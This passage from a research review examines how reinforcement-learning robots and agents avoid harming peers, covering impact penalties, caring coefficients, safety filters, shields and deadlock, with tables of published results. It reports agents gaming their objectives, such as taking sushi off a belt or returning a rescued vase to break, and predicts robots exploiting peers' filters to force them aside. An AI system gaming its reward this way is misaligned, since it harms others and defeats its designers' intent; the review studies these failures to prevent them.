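These experiments are also weak evidence about harm to peers. In most of the tasks, the "agents" were parts of one robot's body, such as the legs of a simulated ant, and the limits were on running into unsafe areas. The results show that several learners can keep to a limit together, but nobody measured whether one harmed another.

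Lei, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained two separate four-legged robots to carry a load through a gate 1.5 metres wide. The pair shared one budget for collisions and for pulling in opposite directions. A robot with a larger share can move more boldly and take the lead, so the training program searched for the division that gave the best overall performance. The table shows the results of 30 simulated trials per method.

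| Method | Trials with a collision | Trials in which the pair arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, one shared policy | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Fixed penalty, separate policies | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Budget divided equally | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| MACPO with a divided budget | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| Budget divided by the search | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Budgets did better in this comparison, although Lei and colleagues report no tests with heavier penalties, which might have reduced the collisions. A collision rate needs a success rate beside it, because the MACPO robots never hit anything but hardly ever got through the gate. The collisions were with obstacles, and the robots were teammates joined by their load, so neither had anything to gain by harming the other.

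### Giving weight to the peer's return

Penalties and budgets both require designers to decide in advance what counts as harm. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues instead add the peer's own prospects to the agent's reward. In their first version, the agent finishes its task before the peer starts. The agent earns its usual reward r, multiplied by a coefficient α₁, and on its last step also receives

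γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) V(s′)

Here s′ is the state the agent leaves the world in, and V(s′) is the return the peer can expect from there. The agent may not know what the peer wants, so the formula averages over several possible functions V, weighting each by its probability P(V). The "caring coefficient" α₂ sets how much the peer's expected return counts, and when it is zero the agent maximises only its own reward.

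This formula also rewards the agent for helping. A variant that counts only losses replaces V(s′) with min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the state at the start. The agent then loses reward if it leaves the peer worse off than at the start, but gains nothing by leaving it better off. It can still harm the peer without losing reward if it compensates for the harm. For example, a robot could dent a peer and then charge the peer's battery until the peer's expected return was back to its starting value.

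When both agents act at the same time, as in the corridor, the agent receives a share of the peer's reward at every step:

α₁ × (own reward) + α₂ × (peer's expected reward)

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested this in Craft-World, a grid where two agents each had to build a box. Each needed wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. The second agent followed fixed rules. The table shows each agent's return with α₁ = 1.

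| Caring coefficient α₂ | Learning agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

With a coefficient near zero, the learner left with the key, so the other agent could never finish. Returning the key lowered the learner's score by 1 point and saved the other agent 90, so any coefficient above 1/90 was enough to make the learner return it. With a coefficient above 1, the learner also waited for the other agent to use the key first, which raised the other agent's score by 8 points and lowered its own by the same amount.

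Suppose the peer in the corridor loses 10 points if it is damaged. With a 25% chance of damage, it loses an average of 2.5 points per push. With α₁ = 1, pushing is worth 13 − 2.5α₂ to the robot.

| Best alternative to pushing | Return | The robot stops pushing once α₂ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the peer to leave | 11 | 0.8 |
| Take the detour | 8 | 2 |
| Refuse the job | 0 | 5.2 |

A robot with α₂ = 1 gives its peer's return the same weight as its own. It waits for a peer that will leave, but pushes a broken-down peer when the only alternative is the detour, because it gains 5 points while the peer loses 2.5. Equal weighting therefore rules out harm only when the peer would lose more than the robot gains.

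Subtracting a peer's losses from the robot's reward discourages forced yielding better than a damage penalty does. Suppose the robot gains 3 points by driving straight at an oncoming peer instead of waiting, and the peer loses 4 points by backing into a doorway. The robot will wait if the coefficient on the peer's loss is above 0.75, because the weighted loss is then greater than the 3-point gain.

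Raising the coefficient isn't always safer. In another example from *Be Considerate*, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through. With a coefficient of 1 for the owner, the acting agent goes round. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence. The fence protects the owner but forces the third agent onto the longer path as well, even though the acting agent gives the third agent's return the same weight as its own.

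The version that adds the peer's prospects at the end also has a loophole, because an agent that has harmed its peer can avoid the loss by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that an optimal agent will still finish if it loses points at every step and future rewards are not discounted, but other tasks may not meet those conditions.

### Impact measures and the incentive to interfere

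Impact measures, which penalise change in general, need neither a list of harms nor a model of any peer's goals. At each step the agent receives

r − β × d(s; s′)

where s is the actual state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The choice of baseline matters most when other agents are present.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed measuring the difference by what the agent can still bring about. They define R(x; y) as the discounted reachability of state y from state x. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state 10 steps away has a reachability of 0.90, one 20 steps away has 0.82, and one the agent can never reach has 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

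d(s; s′) = average over y of max{ R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 }

An agent that pushes a peer into an alcove can still reach nearly all the same states if the peer can drive out again, but an agent that permanently tips a peer over can no longer reach any state in which the peer is upright. A cruder measure, which checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty for any permanent change. After one such change, the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid more.

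The simplest baseline for an impact penalty is the starting state of the world. This is dangerous around other agents because the agent can be penalised for changes they make. Krakovna and colleagues built a grid in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Once the person eats the sushi, the agent can't reach any state that contains it. Penalising the agent for lost reachability relative to the starting state therefore gives it a reason to stop the person from eating by taking the sushi off the belt. Agents with this penalty learned to do so, while an agent with no impact penalty left the sushi alone most of the time.

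The same could happen in the corridor. Suppose a second robot is about to seal a carton that can't be reopened once sealed. The delivery robot doesn't need the carton, but a penalty with a starting-state baseline would lower the delivery robot's reward once the carton was sealed. It could avoid the penalty by pinning the second robot against the wall.

Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing (an inaction baseline) removes this incentive, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But this baseline can lead the agent to undo what it was rewarded for. In a second grid, the agent earned reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing.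 A robot rewarded for pulling a stalled machine clear of a closing fire door might likewise push the machine back afterwards.

Krakovna and colleagues preferred a stepwise baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its last action. Combined with relative reachability, it avoided both problems in their grid environments. However, doing nothing can itself cause harm. If an agent driving on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash and spill the coffee inside, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling the coffee itself. Similarly, if a heavy delivery robot is already rolling towards a peer and would hit it without braking, the collision is part of the baseline and the robot isn't penalised for it.

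### Preserving future tasks

A later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), defines the problem with the sushi precisely. It considers an agent whose reward for the task is set to zero, leaving only the extra reward meant to prevent side effects. If some policy then earns more than the default course of action, such as doing nothing, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

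Their method rewards an agent for remaining able to do other tasks later. Each possible future task is to reach a particular state, and it is worth γ^N if the agent could get there in N steps. By itself, this reward gives the agent a reason to stop the person from eating the sushi, so that it could still be delivered later. The method therefore adds an imaginary second agent, which starts from wherever the default policy would have led and needs N′ steps to reach the same state. The task is then worth γ^max(N, N′), so the agent gets credit only for what would also have been possible by default. If the agent could deliver the sushi somewhere in 5 steps, that task would be worth 0.95 under the first formula but nothing under the second, because by default the person eats the sushi and N′ is infinite.

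The researchers compared this method with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. The table gives the number of unwanted acts per episode after training. In the last grid, the agent collected two coins and could trap two boxes against the walls along the way.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box pushed into corner | Boxes trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
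| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no default policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with default policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are exact calculations, which are practical only in tiny worlds. When a neural network estimated the values, the version with a default policy took the sushi 0.05 times per episode, compared with 0.64 for the version without a default policy. The version with a default policy also broke the vase 0.12 times per episode and pushed the box into the corner 0.22 times. The proof that the method removes the incentive to interfere covers only worlds without randomness.

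The 2020 method compares the agent with a default policy that runs from the beginning of the episode, the kind of baseline that led agents to put the vase back in 2018. The researchers returned to it because the stepwise version misses delayed harm. In their example, an agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the stepwise penalty gives the agent no reason to go back. But closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both undo a change the agent made, so a baseline that rewards an agent for undoing harmful changes can also reward it for undoing something useful.

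Both of these methods count what the acting agent could do later, but a peer may have different abilities. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues compared an agent that protected only its own future abilities with one that considered the other agent's return. They used simulated kitchens where a second cook worked after the first. In one kitchen, the second cook might be allergic to peanuts. The agent that protected only its own abilities took one step to clean up, and the allergic cook couldn't work there. The agent that considered the other cook's return took two steps to disinfect the kitchen, and the other cook lost nothing. In another kitchen, a shorter cook needed an extra step to reach the salt after the self-protecting agent had used the kitchen, but not after the agent that considered others.

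### Penalising changes to a person's path

The robots in the yielding crowds could keep their collision rates low because people moved out of the way. Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *SACSoN*, penalise a robot for making people do this, even if it never touches them. They trained a network to predict where a person will walk, given where the robot is about to go. For each plan, the network predicts the person's path if the robot carries out the plan and if it stops to give way. The penalty is the average squared distance between the two paths over the next eight steps, so the penalty is four times as large for a plan that shifts someone by 2 metres as for one that shifts them by 1 metre.

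This comparison also discourages interference, since blocking a person changes their path. But it treats welcome and unwelcome changes alike, so a robot could be penalised for opening up a shorter route for someone.

Training the network required examples of people reacting to robots. Hirose and colleagues collected over 75 hours of robot driving in offices, with more than 4,000 encounters. For half of the data, they gave the robot an incentive to approach people, so that it would record more reactions. They then trained the final policy on this data with the path penalty and a second penalty for entering anyone's personal space. Training minimised an objective calculated from predictions, rather than using rewards from trial and error among real people.

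In the main test, each version of the robot made 15 trips past people in real buildings.

| Version | Reached the goal | Collisions with people | Collisions with objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither penalty | 80% | 20 | 6 |
| Both penalties, data without the incentive to approach | 67% | 8 | 11 |
| Both penalties, data with the incentive to approach | 100% | 1 | 2 |

The fall from 20 collisions to 1 is encouraging, and 17 volunteers also rated the last version best. But Hirose and colleagues added both penalties at once, so the path penalty may not account for all of the improvement. They also didn't report how far people strayed from their intended paths, which would have been the most direct test of whether the robot forced them to give way.

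Here too, the choice of baseline means the penalty misses some obstruction. The robot predicts the person's path if it follows its plan and compares that with the path it predicts if it stops where it is, rather than if it were absent. If it parks in a doorway, both predictions show the person squeezing past, so the path penalty is zero. Hirose and colleagues note that the method could compare against an absent robot instead. Their version also considers only the nearest moving person, so a robot could make way for one person by cutting off another.

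### Knowing what a peer has to lose

A robot can predict that a person will step aside without knowing whether they mind. Methods that count the peer's return need knowledge of whether the peer minds, and *Be Considerate* assumes the agent already has it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that this knowledge could come from observing the environment, from simulations or from asking many people. They warn that an agent with the wrong information may count its actions as protecting others when they don't.

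One of their formulas handles uncertainty by considering only the worst possibility. Suppose a damaged peer has a 90% chance of losing 2 points and a 10% chance of losing 82, perhaps because it is carrying urgent medicine. The average loss is still 10 points, so a robot with a coefficient of 1 would push a broken-down peer rather than take the detour. The worst-case formula counts a push as a loss to the peer of 0.25 × 82 = 20.5 points, so the robot would refuse the job rather than push. This protects peers with unusual needs, but a robot that treats disaster as possible in every contact may never get anything done.

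Even a perfect record of the peer's behaviour wouldn't show how much its losses should count. If the peer's designers multiplied all its rewards by 10, its best policy would stay the same, but the expected loss from a push would rise from 2.5 to 25. A robot with a coefficient of 1 that used to push would then refuse the job. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that agents may earn rewards on very different scales, and that it may be hard to find coefficients that correct for this.

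A peer's future return can also be a poor measure of its interests. A broken-down robot that will make no more deliveries has no future return to lose, so another robot that counted only future deliveries could push it without penalty, however high the pusher's caring coefficient. To protect the broken robot, the designers would have to count the cost of repairing it.

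## Limits on the actions a robot may take

A robot that loses points for damaging a peer will still push it if pushing earns enough reward, and constrained reinforcement learning limits harm only on average. A safety filter checks every action the policy proposes, just before the motors carry it out, and changes or blocks any action that breaks a fixed rule. If the rule forbids contact, the robot can't push a peer, however much reward it would gain.

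The filter doesn't change what the robot gains from having its peer out of the way, so a policy trained with the same reward may find another way to get the same result.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

Take two disc-shaped robots, each 40 centimetres across, whose controllers set their velocities directly. Let d be the distance between their centres and D the smallest distance allowed. The margin between them is h = d − D. A simple rule keeps h from reaching zero by limiting how fast it can shrink:

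rate of change of h ≥ −a × h

Since D is constant, the margin shrinks at the speed at which the robots approach each other. The rule therefore becomes

closing speed ≤ a(d − D)

With D = 0.5 metres and a = 1 per second, the robots may approach each other at 1.0 metre per second when they are 1.5 metres apart, but at only 0.2 metres per second when they are 0.7 metres apart. If they start 1.5 metres apart and always approach as fast as the rule allows, they are 0.87 metres apart after one second and 0.64 after two, and they never reach 0.5. Their bodies would touch at 0.4 metres, so the rule prevents pushing. Increasing a lets them brake later.

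The function h is a simple control barrier function. *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (2021) gives three general conditions for such functions. The function must be zero or more in every starting state and negative in every dangerous state, and wherever it is zero or more, the robot's action must keep the function's value from falling faster than the rule allows. If all three conditions hold, the robot never enters a dangerous state.

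The filter then looks for the permitted command closest to the one the policy proposed, as Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016) describe in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*. If the policy proposes driving the delivery robot at 1.5 metres per second towards another robot parked 1.5 metres away, the filter reduces the speed to 1.0 metres per second. If the policy proposes moving at right angles to the line between the two robots, the filter leaves the command unchanged.

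### Sharing the limit between robots

The limit applies to the two robots' combined closing speed, so they need a way to divide it. A common method, which Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) tested in *GCBF+*, gives each robot half. When the robots are 1.5 metres apart, each may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second. An obstacle won't change its speed to avoid a collision, so a robot approaching one has to keep the closing speed within the limit by itself.

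An equal split fails if the other robot doesn't take its half of the responsibility. For example, a visiting robot with no filter might drive at the delivery robot at 1.0 metre per second, starting 1.5 metres away. If the delivery robot approaches as fast as its half of the limit allows, they come closer than the minimum distance after 0.8 seconds. If it takes full responsibility instead, it stops immediately and then backs away, reaching 0.8 metres per second by the time they are 0.7 metres apart. This is safe if there is room behind it, but it lets the visitor force the delivery robot to give way without touching it. A broken-down robot doesn't cause this problem because it isn't approaching.

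Equal shares also make little sense for robots with very different brakes. Wang and colleagues limit the closing speed to

√( 2(αᵢ + αⱼ)(d − D) )

where αᵢ and αⱼ are the greatest accelerations of the two robots. With accelerations of 3 and 1 metres per second squared and a margin of 1 metre, they may close at 2.8 metres per second. The more agile robot gets three-quarters of the shared limit, which means more freedom when there is room and more of the braking when there isn't. If it fails to brake, the other robot needs 4 metres of margin to cancel the closing speed and has only 1.

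When designers choose the shares, they therefore decide how much each agent must give up to avoid a collision. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) describes an agent's share as how far the agent will depart from its desired action to satisfy the common limit.

### Reciprocal collision avoidance

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), the rule that the simulated pedestrians in CrowdNav followed, restricts velocities by looking a short time ahead. Each robot repeats the following steps many times a second:

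1. For each neighbour, it works out which relative velocities would lead to a collision within a set time, such as 2 seconds.
2. If the current relative velocity is one of these, it finds the smallest change that would avoid the collision.
3. It takes responsibility for half of that change, which rules out some of its own velocities.
4. From the velocities that no neighbour has ruled out, it picks the one closest to the velocity it wanted.

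For example, two robots that must stay 0.5 metres apart are driving straight at each other from 2.5 metres away, each at 1 metre per second. To stay far enough apart, they must change their relative velocity by at least 0.4 metres per second, mostly sideways, so each robot contributes 0.2. If only one robot makes its change, they are still on a collision course. Each time that robot recalculates, it makes half of the remaining change and leaves the other half to the other robot, which isn't cooperating.

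In *Fully Distributed Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Long and colleagues (2018) point out that ORCA assumes perfect knowledge of nearby agents' positions, velocities and shapes. The original version also assumes that robots can move in any direction, which many wheeled robots can't. One adaptation allows for this by doubling each robot's effective radius, so two robots 40 centimetres wide would need a corridor 1.6 metres wide to pass each other, instead of 0.8 metres.

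### Shielding a group of learners

When agents choose from a list of separate moves, a filter on those moves is often called a shield. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) built shields for several agents learning at once.

The designers write the safety rule in a formal language, for example that two agents must never occupy the same cell. They also supply a rough model of the world, which might contain only the distance between the agents and how each pair of moves changes it. A program combines the rule and the model into a game and finds every state from which the agents can stay safe indefinitely. During learning, the shield checks the agents' joint action at each step. If that action would lead outside these states, the shield replaces it with a safe one, changing as few agents' moves as possible. The agents whose moves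 it changed lose points, and all the agents learn from the result of the corrected action.

In one example, two agents stand in neighbouring cells. One chooses to stay, and the other chooses to move into the first agent's cell. The shield makes both stay and subtracts 1 point from the agent that tried to move.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested this on four maps with two agents each. Agents earned 100 points for reaching their targets and lost 30 for hitting each other. The table shows results for a learning method, CQ-learning, with and without a single shield covering both agents.

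| Map | Collisions, no shield | Collisions, shield | Steps, no shield | Steps, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.4 | 0 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 0 | 11.0 | 12.1 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 0 | 42.9 | 28.4 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 0 | 14.0 | 12.0 |

The shielded agents were faster on three of the maps, so the shield didn't always slow them down. Some of the collisions without a shield may have been accidents, because 5% of the agents' moves were still exploratory in these tests.

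Raising the collision penalty was a poor substitute for limiting the agents' actions. With a simpler learning method, higher penalties didn't eliminate collisions, and on two maps the agents stopped trying to reach their targets. GT Sophy similarly became overly cautious when its developers raised the penalty for any contact.

A single shield becomes much harder to compute as agents are added, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues couldn't produce one for more than two agents on these maps. They therefore also tried dividing the space into blocks, each with its own shield. An agent can cross into another block only if both blocks' shields allow it. With four agents and 20,000 training episodes, this reduced collisions from about 207 to zero in one task and from about 14,419 to zero in another. In the second task, however, the shielded agents earned less reward than the unshielded ones.

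### Tests with larger groups

When several robots are close together, there may be no command that satisfies every limit. If a robot in a corridor has another robot 0.7 metres away on each side, and both approach at 0.5 metres per second, the limits require it to retreat from each of them at 0.3 metres per second. It can't, because moving away from one means moving towards the other.

In *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, Sah and Keshavan (2026) measured how often this happens. They simulated groups of 6 to 12 robots crossing a square 5.2 metres wide and compared ways of dividing each pair's limit between the two robots. The table shows results for robots with different acceleration limits.

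| Division of each limit | Steps when some robot had no permitted command | Runs that broke the safety distance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 51.0% | 118 of 160 |
| Weighted by capability | 49.2% | 121 of 160 |
| Recalculated at every step | 6.2% | 24 of 160 |

The third method gives more of the work to robots that have room to manoeuvre, but in 15% of its runs the robots still broke the limit that the filter was meant to enforce. The method also needs a computer with access to the state of every robot, which a hospital may not have if its robots come from different companies. Sah and Keshavan have not yet tested the method on real robots.

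It is difficult to write a good barrier function by hand for robots that can't change speed or direction quickly, so some researchers train a neural network instead. Zhang and colleagues trained one network to represent the barrier and another to control the robots. They counted a state as safe only if the robots could continue for a set number of steps without a collision. When they shortened this to 4 steps, safety fell, because robots that haven't yet collided may already be unable to avoid a collision.

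Training used 8 agents, and testing used up to 1,024. In tests with 256 or 1,024 agents and 128 obstacles, over 98% of agents reached their goals without a collision. In harder settings, such as realistic simulated drones, the reported success rates were over 55%. A learned barrier is only an approximation, so the mathematical guarantee doesn't automatically apply to it.

The comparison with InforMARL, a reinforcement-learning method with a collision penalty, shows a trade-off between avoiding collisions and reaching goals. As the space filled up, InforMARL's agents still reached their goals almost every time, but far more of them collided. Agents with the learned barrier collided less, but fewer reached their goals. The performance of hand-written barriers depended on the rate a. A low rate kept agents about as safe as the learned barrier but stopped many from reaching their goals, while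 a higher rate required more braking than the agents could produce.

These results are little evidence of whether agents would harm each other for gain. Agents in the simulator kept moving after a collision as if nothing had happened, so none could gain by knocking another out of the way. Sah and Keshavan's robots followed a fixed rule for driving to their goals and had no reward to maximise.

### Deadlock and the freezing robot

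Two filtered robots that meet head-on in a narrow corridor slow down and stop about half a metre apart, in deadlock. Both could safely reverse, but each policy keeps outputting a forward command, and the filter replaces it with the closest permitted command, which is to stand still.

Zhang and colleagues think deadlock may explain why fewer of their agents arrived as density rose. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) uses the same controller but leaves out obstacles when testing increasing numbers of agents, because of a known problem with deadlocks around them. In *FORMULA* (2026), four robots with learned barriers stalled in front of a crossing until the program detected the stall and shifted their target positions.

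Another solution is to decide in advance which robot should give way. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, assign a weight to each robot in a pair, and the robot with the lower weight tends to yield. They prove that deadlock at a crossing is impossible if every robot's own controller would accelerate from a standstill and one robot has the higher weight in all its pairs. In a simulation with two robots, the one with a weight of 2 crossed before the one with a weight of 1, and swapping the weights reversed the order. But when the robot with the higher weight broke down 10 metres before the crossing, the other went first.

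This method doesn't help two robots that meet head-on, since one of them would have to reverse and these robots can't. It also lets whoever sets the weights decide which robots yield. If a hospital always gave its own robots the higher weight, visiting robots would bear all the delays.

A single robot can also stop because every move seems too dangerous, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Under the rule above, a robot that assumes anyone nearby might walk towards it at 1 metre per second has to back away from everyone within 1.5 metres. Halfway between two people 2 metres apart, it has no permitted command, even if both are standing still. Designers can prevent this by assuming that people will make way, but the robot may then hit anyone who doesn't, as robots trained in crowds that made way did.

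### Harm without contact

A distance limit stops the delivery robot from shoving a peer into a side room or climbing on it to reach a shelf. It also prevents some collateral harm if the filter accounts for the robot's full shape. If the filter measures distance from the centre of the robot and ignores the trailer, the trailer can still clip a parked machine's sensor mast.

The robot can still stop a peer from working by trapping it, and the peer's own filter makes this easier. If the delivery robot parks in the middle of a doorway 1.3 metres wide, a peer of the same size could just squeeze past with their centres 0.45 metres apart. But the peer's filter requires at least 0.5 metres between centres, so it has to stay in the room. In OpenAI's food-protection game, a distance limit would have stopped the hiders from pushing seekers into a corner, but not from closing off a corner where a seeker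 was already standing.

A robot can also use another robot without touching it. For example, it can still follow half a metre behind a larger one and let it take the collisions.

Forced yielding is the hardest of the four behaviours to prevent with a distance limit, because the filter restricts approaching a peer but not following one. If a peer backs away at 0.3 metres per second, the delivery robot can follow at the same speed without reducing the distance. It could drive up to the peer, stop at the minimum distance and wait for the peer's deadlock procedure to make the peer reverse. Training would reward this if waiting took less time than the detour.

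That is a prediction from the rules, and there seems to be no published test of whether reward-maximising robots learn to exploit their peers' filters. Researchers could adapt the four-condition test to check this by training the robot beside peers that reverse after a stand-off and comparing the result with training beside peers that never do. To discourage the behaviour, designers would still need a reward term that penalises delaying the peer, such as the path penalty in SACSoN.

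### Errors in sensing and braking

The guarantee depends on the filter having accurate information. In the example, the minimum distance leaves 10 centimetres between the robots' bodies, so a sensor that overestimates distance by 10 centimetres could let them touch. *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (2019) extends the method to uncertain measurements. A simpler precaution is to add the largest likely error to D, but this makes more narrow corridors impassable.

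A filter can also require more braking than a robot can manage. The rule lets the delivery robot approach a parked peer at 1.0 metre per second when the margin is 1 metre. If a heavy load limits its braking to 0.4 metres per second squared, it needs 1.25 metres to stop and will hit the peer. *Collision-Aware Density-Driven Control of Multi-Agent Systems via Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds a second barrier, which lowers the permitted speed towards an obstacle early enough for the robot to brake.

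### Tasks that need contact

A robot that helps a patient to stand, or carries a bed with another robot, can't stay half a metre away. Designers can instead limit the force it applies. The filter has to predict or measure that force, and also limit speed before contact, because a fast robot can hit hard before its force sensor responds.

A force limit permits some behaviour that a distance limit excludes. A limit of 50 newtons would prevent a robot from sliding a 20-kilogram peer across a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.3, which takes about 59 newtons. It would also prevent any robot heavier than about 5 kilograms from standing on a peer, because the robot's weight alone would exceed the limit. But a robot could still push aside a 10-kilogram peer, which takes only 29 newtons, or one on free-rolling wheels, which takes much less. It could also hold a light peer against a wall for an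 hour without exceeding 50 newtons. To prevent a robot from pushing its peers out of the way or pinning them, as well as from injuring them, designers would have to limit how far it moves them and how long it holds them.

### Filtering during training or only afterwards

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) notes that a shield, which filters an agent's actions, can keep agents safe both while they learn and after deployment. Whether the filter is present during training affects what the robot learns. In the corridor, a robot trained without a filter learns to push, for a return of 13. If its designers add a filter only at deployment, it drives up to a broken-down peer, stops, and keeps trying to go forward, losing a point at every step. A robot trained with the filter learns that it cannot push and takes the detour instead, for a return of 8.

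Filtering a robot's actions during training also prevents damage while it explores. Fan and colleagues estimate that a robot must collide billions of times to learn to avoid collisions, so they trained in simulation. They then added a cautious policy that takes over in emergencies.

A robot trained with a filter may come to depend on it. If driving at a peer always ends in a gentle automatic stop, training gives the policy no incentive to slow down by itself, and the robot could be dangerous if the filter fails. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues discourage this by deducting reward for every move the filter corrects. Training with a filter also gives a policy much more practice at whatever the filter still allows, including blocking doorways.

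ElSayed-Aly and colleagues compared shielded training with training without a shield, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from shielding during training. To find out, researchers could train one policy with a shield and one without, then test each with the shield on and off. They would need to record collisions, how often the shield stepped in and how long peers were delayed, because a policy that would ram its peers without the shield and one that drives round them could both finish with no collisions when the shield is on.
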